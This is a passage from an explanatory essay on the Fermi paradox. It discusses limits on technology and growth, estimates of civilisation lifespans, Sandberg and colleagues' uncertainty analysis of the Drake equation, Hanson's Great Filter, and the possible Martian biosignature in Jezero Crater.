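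A physical limit on technology would apply to every species, so it is a good candidate for a shared cause. It would explain why astronomers have found no Dyson spheres. Corbet's evidence includes signs that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, and the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. But trends over a few decades in one species are weak evidence of what is possible over millions of years.

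The ceiling would not necessarily prevent interstellar travel either. Corbet accepts that near-future technology might reach the nearest stars, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that a civilisation could settle the galaxy with ships no faster than our interplanetary probes. The energy required might be a more effective barrier. They cite an estimate by Ashworth that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would need 6,900 zettajoules, about six years' output for a civilisation of 900 billion people spread through its solar system. That requirement could deter settlers everywhere, but small probes would need far less energy.

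Corbet therefore proposes that boredom and fear limit the spread of probes. Explorers learn less from each new civilisation at the same technological plateau, but still worry that their self-replicating probes might become dangerous. He supposes that they stop after meeting 100 others. At 0.1% of light speed, the probes would take about 1.85 million years to reach that point and would travel roughly 1,800 light-years.

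This limit does not explain why no probe has reached us. If every civilisation explores until it has met 100 others, then each one, including ours, should on average have been found by 100 others. Even if only the first explorer in each region sends probes, the Sun should lie in someone's region. Corbet suggests instead that civilisations may detect one another's radio leakage and lose interest before building probes. He concedes that the weakest part of the argument may be that it requires either enough civilisations to stop exploring or none of them to want self-replicating probes.

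Future radio searches could test Corbet's numbers. He cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction in Australia and South Africa, might detect a twin of the Earth up to about 650 light-years away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through his model galaxy, about ten would lie within that distance. If a sufficiently sensitive search found none, that would be evidence against there being 100,000 civilisations that leak radio signals as ours does. Corbet adds that a confirmed beacon, a confirmed Dyson sphere, or a confirmed alien artefact in the Solar System would disprove his hypothesis.

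Limits on growth could restrict the spread of civilisations more than limits on technology do. Haqq-Misra and Baum, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), argue that exponential growth cannot last, so civilisations either collapse or grow too slowly to have reached us. Wright and colleagues reply that a civilisation can settle other stars without a growing population at home. If each colony launched one ship every 10,000 years at 30 kilometres a second, settlers would fill the galaxy within a billion years. The sustainability argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why stable civilisations never launch even that few ships, or why all civilisations collapse first.

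### Short or interrupted lives

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, a preprint, use the silence to estimate how long civilisations can last. They shorten the Drake equation to

N = H × f × L/T

where H is the number of habitable Earth-like planets in the galaxy, f is now the fraction of them that produce a technological civilisation, L is its lifetime, and T is the five billion years for which a planet supports life. They take H as one million and f as 1, so that N = L/5,000. If on average no more than one civilisation exists at a time, L can be at most 5,000 years.

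The limit changes in direct proportion to the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible.

| Habitable planets | Limit if all produce civilisations | Limit if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 years | 5 million years |
| 1 million | 5,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 10 million | 500 years | 50,000 years |

The requirement that N be no greater than 1 goes beyond the evidence. Rahvar and Rouhani treat the lack of radio signals as a nearly complete census of the galaxy over the past 100,000 years, but astronomers have searched only a tiny fraction of the possible signals. They also acknowledge that lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years are consistent with the lack of signals, because several civilisations could exist at once and end before they found one another. Finding even a few other civilisations alive now would invalidate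 the 5,000-year limit.

An average lifetime of 5,000 years would not prevent all interstellar travel either. By their estimate, a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would need about 3,000 years to reach the nearest Earth-like planet. If the risk of ending is the same every year, more than half of civilisations would last that long. Their assumptions imply a million civilisations over five billion years, so roughly half a million would have had time for the journey, and something other than a short lifetime must have stopped them all.

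Technology itself may destroy civilisations. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, argues that advances in biotechnology could give thousands or millions of individuals the power to end a civilisation. In his model, the number of surviving civilisations halves with each median lifetime, so about one in 1,000 survives for ten median lifetimes and one in 10<sup>24</sup> for 80. Nuclear war or artificial intelligence might have a similar effect.

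Sotos has to assume that every civilisation develops this biotechnology before it becomes a vigorous coloniser. The order matters because, as Wright and colleagues point out, a self-sufficient colony could repopulate the home planet after a disaster. Once a species founds settlements faster than it loses them, it keeps spreading even if its home world is lost. Disaster must therefore strike every civilisation after it gains the power to destroy itself and before it founds an independent colony. Evidence that even one civilisation had survived this period would count against the explanation.

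Collapse need not be permanent. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026), also a preprint, simulates ten futures for humanity over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In the model, a civilisation uses up resources at a fixed rate. It collapses when they run out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, then restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

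In the future called "Living with the Land", for example, the civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with only 60 units, which last 24 years. This cycle of dormancy and restart repeats, so the civilisation is active for about 38% of the millennium.

This was the lowest share of active time, or duty cycle, among the ten futures, and the highest was 100%. Seven futures collapsed in every run. But Blanco and colleagues based most of the settings on a story about each future and had no data to calibrate them. Two futures could not collapse because their settings included no resource depletion or disasters. For most of the others, the outcome depended mainly on how fast they used resources and how much they recovered after a collapse.

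Blanco and colleagues suggest that we may hear nothing because many civilisations are dormant, but the effect is small in their results. If every civilisation were active only 38% of the time, the number active at any moment would fall by less than a factor of three.

Blanco and colleagues also recognise that lasting traces would weaken the explanation. Satellites in high orbits could survive for 10,000 to 100,000 years, and tetrafluoromethane, an industrial gas, stays in the air for about 50,000 years. If civilisations commonly leave such traces, we could detect dormant civilisations too. If a future telescope found no long-lived industrial gases on many Earth-like planets, that would be evidence against a galaxy full of dormant civilisations.

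The simulations leave out interstellar expansion, so they do not address Fact A. Recovery could even make Fact A harder to explain, because a civilisation gets a new chance to expand each time it rebuilds.

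## Whether uncertainty alone removes the paradox

The universality requirement matters only if civilisations arise often. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of Oxford University argue that nobody has had good grounds to be confident that they do. They attribute that confidence to the usual practice of multiplying one best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. This treats unknown factors as known, and can make an empty galaxy look practically impossible when our knowledge leaves it quite likely.

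### Why single guesses mislead

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post on the paper, illustrates the error with a coin toss. Suppose God makes 10 billion alien civilisations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody who knew about the coin would be surprised to find no aliens.

Sandberg and colleagues work through a case closer to the Drake equation. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and the best guess for each is 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is

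(1 − 10<sup>-9</sup>)<sup>100 billion</sup> ≈ e<sup>-100</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>-44</sup>

If we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, each factor still averages 0.1 and the average number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy had no civilisations in 21.45% of the draws.

A few low factors can leave the galaxy empty. If three of the nine factors are 0.02 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.8. High factors cannot easily make up for this, because none can be more than twice its average. The expected number is below about nine in half of all draws, but the average is still 100 because a minority of draws produce much higher numbers.

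### Resampling the published guesses

To apply this to the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first measured uncertainty by how much published estimates disagree. Estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% are above 100. Anyone who accepted one of those higher estimates would face a serious paradox.

Sandberg and colleagues split the estimates into their separate factors, picked one published value at random for each factor, and multiplied them. After many repetitions, the median N was 100 and the mean was 53 million. However, 30% of the products were below 1, and 10% were below 10<sup>-10</sup>, which is low enough that we would be alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is much less certain than the 30% figure, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 20%, compared with 27% to 52%.

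N is an expected number, so a galaxy with N = 1 still has about a 37% chance of being empty. Sandberg and colleagues use the share of results with N below 1 as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and the exact calculation here differs by only about 1%.

The method measures the spread of opinion, and opinions can all be wrong in the same direction. People who think a search is hopeless have little reason to publish estimates, which would make the sample too optimistic. Estimates like Tipler's could make it too pessimistic. He derived his very low figure from the absence of probes, so it should not count as prior opinion, because that would count the silence twice.

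### Ranges drawn from the science

Their other method sets a range for each factor from what scientists know about it.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub>, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub>, suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>i</sub>, fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f<sub>c</sub>, fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
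| L, years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Within each range, every power of ten is equally likely. The remaining factor is f<sub>l</sub>, for the appearance of life, which Sandberg and colleagues calculate from a rate:

f<sub>l</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λVt</sup>

Here V is the volume of material in which life could begin, t is the time available, and λ is the number of origins of life per unit of volume and time. The product λVt is the expected number of origins on one planet.

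All three are uncertain. The right conditions might last anywhere from ten million to ten billion years, a range of three powers of ten. The volume could vary by 20 powers of ten or more, because the chemistry may work only in thin films near a heat source where the ingredients are unusually concentrated.

The rate λ is the most uncertain of all. Sandberg and colleagues compare the origin of life to the folding of a protein, a chain molecule that works only in the right shape. A moderate-sized protein that tried shapes at random would need far more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured those that do. There was no such evolution before life began, and nobody knows whether some other process provided a comparable shortcut.

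"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also restricts f<sub>l</sub>, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, to life that can keep evolving towards complexity. Early organisms probably used RNA, a relative of DNA, both to store genes and to run their chemistry. If life elsewhere stayed at that stage, or developed a genetic system that evolves too slowly, a planet could have life for billions of years without producing anything intelligent.

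Sandberg and colleagues take 200 powers of ten as a reasonable estimate of the total uncertainty in λVt. They model λVt as a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten and a median of one origin per planet. They consider this median generous to believers in extraterrestrials. The resulting N has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. The model gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

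### Adding the silence

These figures describe what we should expect before considering the evidence. Sandberg and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule separately to four kinds of evidence. The rule reduces the weight of each value of N according to how badly it predicts the evidence.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
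| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's light in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The radio searches barely change the result because they exclude only a very crowded galaxy. If 300 million of the galaxy's 300 billion stars had civilisations, a perfect search of 1,000 stars would find none about 37% of the time. For the G-HAT row, Sandberg and colleagues had to assume a 50% chance that using a whole galaxy's light is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilisation manages it.

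The 99.6% figure depends on the argument from expansion, which assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy and stay. That assumption is false if the explanations involving gaps, limits or collapse are correct. If some shared cause, such as a physical barrier to travel, could keep settlers away however many civilisations existed, the right figure lies between 52% and 99.6%, and it is closer to 52% the more probable that cause is.

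The silence also lowers the estimates of the separate factors, and the most uncertain factor falls furthest. The median of f<sub>l</sub> drops by a factor of between 7 and about 10<sup>37</sup>, depending on the evidence used, while the median of L drops by a factor of about two at most. With these ranges, the silence is much stronger evidence that life is rare than that civilisations are short-lived. Sandberg and colleagues note that this would change if the earlier factors were uncertain by less than seven powers of ten, or if f<sub>c</sub> were radically uncertain.

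### How much depends on the origin of life

The result comes almost entirely from the range for f<sub>l</sub>. With a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, there is only about a 2% chance that between 1% and 99% of suitable planets have life. The rest of the distribution is split about evenly between a galaxy where nearly all suitable planets have life and one where almost none do.

If life arose on every suitable planet, the other ranges would leave only about a 10% chance that N is below 1. They would leave no chance that N is below 10<sup>-10</sup>, because their lowest values multiply to 10<sup>-5</sup>. The 38% chance of being alone in the observable universe therefore depends entirely on the possibility that life is extremely rare.

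Sandberg and colleagues tested the reverse case, setting every factor except f<sub>l</sub> to its most optimistic published value. The uncertainty in f<sub>l</sub> still gave a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The next table shows a similar calculation for smaller uncertainties in f<sub>l</sub>, with the other factors at the top of their ranges and the median still at one origin of life per planet.

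| Standard deviation of λVt, in powers of ten | N below 1 | N below 10<sup>-10</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 33% |
| 20 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.0005% |

Someone who can narrow the rate to within a few powers of ten, and is equally optimistic about the other factors, still has a paradox. The choice of median also matters more in that case. Sandberg and colleagues found that raising the median by ten powers of ten had little effect, but this is because their distribution is so wide. With a standard deviation of ten, the same change would cut the chance that N is below 1 from 12% to 1.4%.

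The figure of 50 is open to doubt, because random protein folding is only an analogy for the origin of life, and the first self-copying molecules may have been short or had help from minerals that speed up reactions. Widening the distribution whenever we learn of something new that we do not understand is also a problem. Because f<sub>l</sub> cannot exceed 1, extra uncertainty mostly adds very low values. If chemists proposed another possible route to life, this ought to make life more likely or leave its probability unchanged. But someone who treated the proposal as further uncertainty, and widened the distribution, would conclude that an empty galaxy had become more likely.

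These objections are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages. But to bring back the paradox, a critic needs evidence that very low rates are wrong, such as a demonstrated route from simple chemistry to evolving cells that would work on many planets. Life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began in time to produce us.

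### A reason not to be surprised

The blog Slate Star Codex concluded that the paradox was "done, solved, kaput". That is fair if the paradox is a contradiction between what we know about life and our failure to detect other civilisations. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that we are alone in the galaxy has no contradiction to resolve, and has much less reason to suppose that every civilisation hides or destroys itself.

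But the 52% describes our knowledge rather than the galaxy, as Sandberg and colleagues say, so it does not show that we are alone. In the coin example, tails would explain the empty sky, but we do not know how the coin landed. If life is common, the silence still needs an explanation, and each proposed explanation faces the same difficulties as before. Hanson's question in *The Great Filter*, which of the standard accounts is wrong, also remains open. Sandberg and colleagues have given a reason to suspect the account of life's origin, since that is where we know least.

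A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post raised a different objection, that most observers would live in the cases where civilisations are common. Whether this objection holds depends on what we may infer from our own existence.

### Nearly empty or nearly full

Another argument for expecting extremes starts from a thought experiment that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1968. Someone adds an unknown chemical to a long row of beakers of water. Jaynes expected it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences in temperature and pressure across the room were just enough to decide the outcome.

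Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, apply this reasoning to civilisations. They divide the galaxy into "seats", which could be planets or star systems. Civilisations arise in empty seats at one rate and disappear from occupied seats at another. The number of seats is finite, which corrects a flaw in the Drake equation, where a large enough L can give more civilisations than there are stars. Once births balance deaths, the share of seats occupied is

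F = r/(1 + r)

where r is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat. If r is 15, about 94% of seats are occupied. If r is 0.001, about 0.1% are.

For F to be between 10% and 90%, r must lie between 1/9 and 9, a span of less than two powers of ten. Our uncertainty about r spans many powers of ten. If r could be anywhere from 10<sup>-30</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance of it falling between 1/9 and 9 would be about 3%. This assumption makes the probability of each value of F proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed this distribution in 1932.

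Kipping and Lewis then rule out a nearly full galaxy. Astronomers have found no other technology, and Earth itself had no technological species for almost all of its history, which would be odd if nearly every site were nearly always occupied. That leaves a nearly empty galaxy or a value of r in a narrow range. A search of 10,000 stars has a good chance of success only if F is well above one in 10,000, so an optimist needs r to be well above that figure but not much above 1. Larger searches may not help much. If r is 10<sup>-30</sup>, searching all 100 billion stars in the galaxy instead of 10,000 raises the chance of success ten-million-fold, but only to one in 10<sup>19</sup>.

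"Nearly empty" can still mean many civilisations, however. With 100 billion seats, Corbet's 100,000 civilisations would give F = 10<sup>-6</sup>, which is very close to zero. How unlikely his figure is depends on how low r might be, and Kipping and Lewis argue that present knowledge sets no sensible lower limit. Their case for pessimism therefore depends on the same long lower tail as that of Sandberg and colleagues.

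The beakers may also be a poor guide to planets. Kipping and Lewis say the argument survives even if conditions vary widely, because there is no reason for the range of conditions to include the point where the outcome switches. But the more conditions vary between planets, the more likely the range is to include that point, and the less surprising an intermediate F becomes.

Another assumption is that births and deaths of civilisations balance. A civilisation now spreading through the galaxy would violate it, but Kipping and Lewis object that filling the galaxy takes so little time that we would have to be living during a brief transition. Kipping later pointed out that this argument does not carry over directly if expanding machines prevent new observers from arising, because a full universe would then contain almost no observers.

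Kipping and Lewis do not extend their pessimism to life in general. Astronomers' observations are consistent both with a galaxy that has microbes on nearly every suitable planet and with one that has almost no life. Finding life of independent origin on another world in the Solar System would favour the first possibility. Unless that life had a genetic system incapable of evolving complexity, the discovery would also remove much of the lower tail of f<sub>l</sub>, and whatever makes civilisations rare would then have to come after the origin of life.

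## The Great Filter

The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes lasting, expanding civilisations rare. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects of going further.

### A product of probabilities

Hanson described the path from dead matter to lasting expansion as a list of stages, which he did not intend to be complete:

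1. a suitable star system, including organic chemicals;
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA;
3. simple single-celled life;
4. complex single-celled life;
5. sexual reproduction;
6. many-celled life;
7. tool-using animals with big brains;
8. our present stage;
9. an explosion of colonisation.

Each stage follows the one before it with some probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that a given starting place leads all the way to a lasting expansion:

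P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>

If there are M starting places and each has a probability P of producing a visible expansion, the expected number of expansions is M × P. The silence is evidence that this number is not much more than one. If it were three, the chance of seeing no expansions would be about 5%, and if it were ten, the chance would be about 0.005%.

The Great Filter is the improbability that P measures. Its size depends on how much of the universe we count. If the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, P is at most about one in a billion. Hanson counted every star in the visible universe and put P at about 10<sup>-22</sup> per star. He argued that a filter letting through one civilisation per galaxy would be too weak, because civilisations expanding from other galaxies should have reached us. His larger filter depends on the assumption that civilisations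 spread between galaxies at nearly the speed of light, so the limit for our own galaxy is more secure.

### Behind us or ahead

The Great Filter can be split into an early filter, which comes before humanity's present stage, and a late filter, which comes after it. Let E be the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and L the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand and last. The chance that a suitable planet produces a civilisation that expands and lasts is then P = E × L. In a galaxy with a billion suitable planets, very different values of E and L can give the same P.

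| E (chance of reaching our stage) | L (chance of expanding from there) | Civilisations that reach our stage | Expected expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |

The silence fits every row equally well, but our prospects are excellent in the top row and terrible in the bottom one. Hanson's argument runs as follows:

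1. The galaxy has a large number of suitable planets, M.
2. M × E × L is not much more than one, or we would see an expansion.
3. So L is not much more than 1/(M × E).
4. Evidence that a past step was easy raises our estimate of E, which lowers this limit on L.
5. We know of nothing that makes humanity more likely to succeed than other civilisations at our stage.
6. So evidence that past steps were easy is evidence that humanity is less likely to expand.

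Step 3 is arithmetic, so most objections concern steps 2 and 5. Step 4 also has an exception, because easy past steps are bad news only when they imply that other civilisations have reached our stage. If E rises from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, the galaxy should still have only 0.1 civilisations at our stage, so the silence puts no limit on L.

An early filter does not guarantee a safe future. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that humanity could be alone in the galaxy and still be very unlikely to survive. If E is one in a billion, the silence is compatible with any value of L.

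### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Because of Hanson's argument, Bostrom hopes that space probes find Mars completely sterile. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the start of life as the main part of the filter, but later steps in our past would remain candidates. Multicellular organisms would rule out more of these steps, and fossils of something like a vertebrate would make it very likely that most of the filter lies ahead of us.

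How much each discovery should change our views depends on where we thought the filter was. Suppose, for illustration, that one step does nearly all the filtering. Someone gives a 40% chance that this step is the origin of life, 30% that it is the rise of complex life, 10% that it is the step from animals to technology, and 20% that it lies ahead. They think humanity has a 50% chance of expanding if the filter is behind us and almost none if it is ahead, and that if life starts easily, there is a 50% chance that it started on Mars.

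| Discovery | Chance that the filter is ahead | Chance that humanity expands |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 40% |
| Mars was always sterile | 14% | 43% |
| Independent microbes | 33% | 33% |
| Independent complex animals | 67% | 17% |
| Ruins of an independent civilisation at our stage | nearly 100% | almost none |

Finding that Mars is sterile would change little, because Mars could easily be sterile even if life is common elsewhere. The effect of finding microbes there depends heavily on the initial probabilities. Someone who was 90% sure that the filter was the origin of life, and kept the other chances in the same proportion, would go from 3% to the same 33%. This matters for anyone who accepts Sandberg and colleagues' case, which relies on the possibility that life almost never begins. These figures leave aside whether we should favour hypotheses that predict more observers like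 us.

Ruins would be the worst news only if their builders had evolved nearby. If the builders had come from another star, the ruins would show that at least one civilisation had managed interstellar travel.

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a reply to Bostrom, disputes his view that a late filter would be bad news. For the galaxy as a whole, a late filter is no worse than an early one, since every row of the first table has the same expected number of expansions. But Bostrom is concerned with humanity, which has already passed any early filter and would still have to face a late one.

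### Signals and other signs of life

Hanson applied the same reasoning to radio signals. Detecting one would show that every step up to radio technology is easier than we thought, so he considered it bad news, and a nearby sender would be worse news than a distant one. By his argument, each failed search is mildly encouraging, although most people who search hope to find a signal.

Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra reviewed the idea about 25 years later for an astronomy symposium, in a paper also called *The Great Filter* (2026), and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that if technosignatures turn out to be about as common as signs of simple life, the filter is probably behind us, because other civilisations would have shown that technology can last.

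The disagreement arises because success can mean either survival or expansion. Many long-lived civilisations would be good evidence that ours can survive. They would also make it more puzzling that none had filled the galaxy, which would be evidence against our ever expanding. Hanson's argument is about expansion, and Wilman and colleagues' optimism is justified only for survival.

Wilman and colleagues also say that finding signs of life but no technosignatures would be evidence of a late filter. That inference is weak, because a galaxy where life is common but never gets past microbes would look the same. Only signs that complex or intelligent life is common would point clearly to a filter ahead.

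### The rock in Jezero Crater

There may soon be evidence that bears on Bostrom's argument. In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a core from a rock in a river valley that once fed a lake in Jezero Crater. Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, reported that mudstones there contain organic carbon and small, iron-rich nodules and spots.

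NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) identifies two minerals in the spots: vivianite, an iron phosphate common around decaying matter on Earth, and greigite, an iron sulphide that some microbes produce. Both can also form without life, through prolonged heat, acidic conditions or reactions with organic compounds. The rocks show no sign of heat or acid, but nobody knows whether organic compounds could have driven the reactions at low temperatures. NASA therefore calls the find a "potential biosignature", meaning it might have a biological origin but needs more study.

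Universe Today's *Ancient Martian River Channel Yields Complex Organics* describes a 2026 study that found large networks of carbon atoms in the same rocks but could not determine whether life had made them. According to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, only samples returned to Earth can settle the question.

In October 2026 the core was still in a tube on Mars, according to CP24's *NASA may already have proof life once existed on another planet* (2026). NASA had planned to collect it, but Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that cost estimates reached 11 billion dollars, with a return as late as 2040, and that the agency's 2026 budget request proposed ending the programme. Congress backed ending it, according to IT之家's *NASA 毅力号发现潜在生物特征样本，然而火星样本返回计划早已取消* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in August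 2026 that the agency would still fetch the samples, but he left open when, and whether robots or astronauts would do it. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and bring samples back around 2031.

A sample returned from Mars might not settle whether life ever existed there. In 1998 Hanson cited recent evidence of microbes in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. Later analyses showed that ordinary geology could produce features easily mistaken for traces of life.

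For now, the Jezero find should shift our estimates only slightly. Suppose such spots are three times as likely on a planet that once had life as on one that never did. Assuming any Martian life arose independently of life on Earth, the chance that the filter lies ahead would rise from 20% to 25% in the example above.

### If Martian life is related to ours

Even if microbes made the spots, that would not show that life began independently on Mars. Impacts throw up rocks that travel between planets, as the Martian meteorite did, and microbes might survive the journey. Hanson observed that if life began once and spread from one planet to the other, we would learn little from the discovery, since we were bound to find at least one origin in our neighbourhood.

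If the earlier example included a 25% chance that rocks would carry life between the planets, finding Martian microbes of unknown ancestry would raise the chance of a filter ahead to 26%, instead of 33%. To justify the full rise to 33%, scientists would need to find a biology different enough from ours to imply a separate origin. Minerals and altered carbon more than three billion years old may not preserve evidence of that difference.

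If the two planets shared ancestry because life began before the Solar System and reached both from elsewhere, life's early steps could have taken perhaps ten billion years, making it more plausible that they were very hard. But life would also have reached many other planets, each with its own chance of taking the later steps. To explain the silence, those later steps would have to be harder.

Extinct microbes would also be consistent with a filter just after the origin of life. Wilman and colleagues describe the "Gaian bottleneck", a hypothesis that young planets soon become uninhabitable unless life takes hold quickly and helps regulate the climate. Mars would fit this hypothesis if it once had microbes that died out. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if the life found is complex, because complex life would have had to survive that period and pass several further steps.

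### A filter with many parts

*Two Types of Future Filters*, a later blog post, defines the filter as the "sum total of all the obstacles", although the name suggests a single barrier. Hanson's original essay also spread it over many steps. He suggested about nine hard biological steps, plus finding the right planet and avoiding self-destruction. If the chance of passing each of these eleven steps is one in 100, the chance of passing them all is 10<sup>-22</sup>, or about one success among all the stars in the visible universe.

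Finding microbes would be less alarming if the filter were spread over many steps. If the discovery showed that one of the eleven steps was easy, the other ten would need an average chance of about one in 160 to keep the overall probability the same, so our chance of passing the last step would fall from 1% to about 0.6%. If fossil vertebrates showed that eight biological steps were easy, the remaining three would need an average chance of about one in 20 million. The remaining steps need not be equally hard, but the comparison shows why finding complex life would matter so much more.

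Wilman and colleagues raise a related objection, that Hanson's list may describe only what happened on Earth. Life elsewhere could take other paths, most of which might never lead to space travel. This changes our picture of the filter, but P already includes the chance that life takes such a path. If some other paths can lead to expansion, the filter on our own path must be even stronger, because those paths have not produced a visible expansion either.

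### A late filter must stop nearly everyone

A late filter must stop almost every civilisation, so a danger that worries us need not be a good candidate. Bostrom notes that asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss some civilisations. A collapse that delays a civilisation by a thousand years makes no difference, since some planets are billions of years older than ours. He thinks the best candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster.

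Astronomers have proposed that gamma-ray bursts could act as a natural filter on many planets at once. These narrow beams of radiation from certain dying stars can destroy a planet's ozone layer from thousands of light-years away. But Wilman and colleagues estimate that a catastrophic supernova or gamma-ray burst now affects the Earth only about once per billion years. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 1% chance of being struck in the ten million years after it reached our stage. Such events might have delayed complex life in the young galaxy, but they are too rare now to be a strong late filter.

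Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even then, a total filter of 10<sup>-22</sup> would need another factor of 10<sup>-16</sup>. He therefore expected most of the filter to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence, which we understand least. For our galaxy alone, however, a late filter could be less extreme if few civilisations have reached our stage.

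### Whether foresight would help

Hanson hoped that knowing about a late filter would make us more careful. But in 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks to humanity's future, pointed out that if nearly all civilisations like ours fail, the strategies they commonly adopt must nearly always fail too. If we adopt a strategy, that is then evidence that it will not work, unless we have reason to think our choice is very unusual.

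If a share s of civilisations adopt a strategy that works with probability q, at least s × q of all civilisations expand. That share can't exceed L, so q is at most L/s. Suppose L is one in a million and one civilisation in 1,000 adopts our strategy. The strategy has at most a one in 1,000 chance of working. For it to have an even chance, no more than two civilisations in a million could have adopted it. Merely knowing about the Great Filter is unlikely to be that rare.

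Shulman compared this to a story philosophers use as a puzzle about decisions. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where he learns that Death had always planned to meet him. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that humanity could escape an unpredictable filter by choosing its strategy at random. They recognise that if every civilisation did this, the random choices might explain the silence. A shorter version of the argument proposes a "meta-random" strategy instead.

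Neither kind of randomness avoids the limit on q, because choosing at random is also a strategy. If many civilisations had tried it and it often worked, some would have expanded. Choosing at random could help only if almost no other civilisation had thought of it.

Shulman's point does not make precautions useless, because we do not know that a strong late filter exists. Precautions are most promising if most of the filter is behind us, which is also the case in which the silence gives us least reason to fear. L could then be one in two, and sensible precautions could work even if every civilisation takes them.

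### Surviving without expanding

L is the chance of lasting expansion, so a low L need not mean extinction. Bostrom also includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends. Hanson allowed that interstellar travel might be effectively impossible, in which case we could survive for a very long time but never go far.

Wilman and colleagues describe a gentler possibility, that civilisations might learn to limit their energy use and never become large enough to be noticed or to settle other stars. If human energy use kept growing at 2.6% a year, within about a century meeting demand would take the equivalent of solar panels on more than 20% of the planet's land. By about 2250, the waste heat would begin to warm the Earth directly. But a stable population several times larger than today's could live well with the equivalent of panels on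 less than 10% of the land.

Hanson still saw cause for concern. He argued that even someone who prefers a stable civilisation should worry if humanity will not live long enough, or be free enough, to have a one in a million chance that some of its descendants leave. A stable society that lasted millions of years and let its members choose would probably have that chance, so stability alone is unlikely to meet the universality requirement.

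### If the silence is incomplete

Some critics at the symposium objected that the search has barely begun, so there may be no silence to explain. Wilman and colleagues replied that we would readily have detected the last step on Hanson's list, an explosion of colonisation. Their reply holds for loud civilisations but is less convincing for patchy settlement or small probes.

The argument would be weaker if we would miss some expanding civilisations. If we would notice only one in 100, the silence would be consistent with about 100 of them in the galaxy, and the limit on L would be 100 times higher. In the bottom row of the first table, the limit would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, which is still very low. The silence would leave our own chances unconstrained only if almost all expansion were too quiet to notice.

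## Hard steps in the history of life

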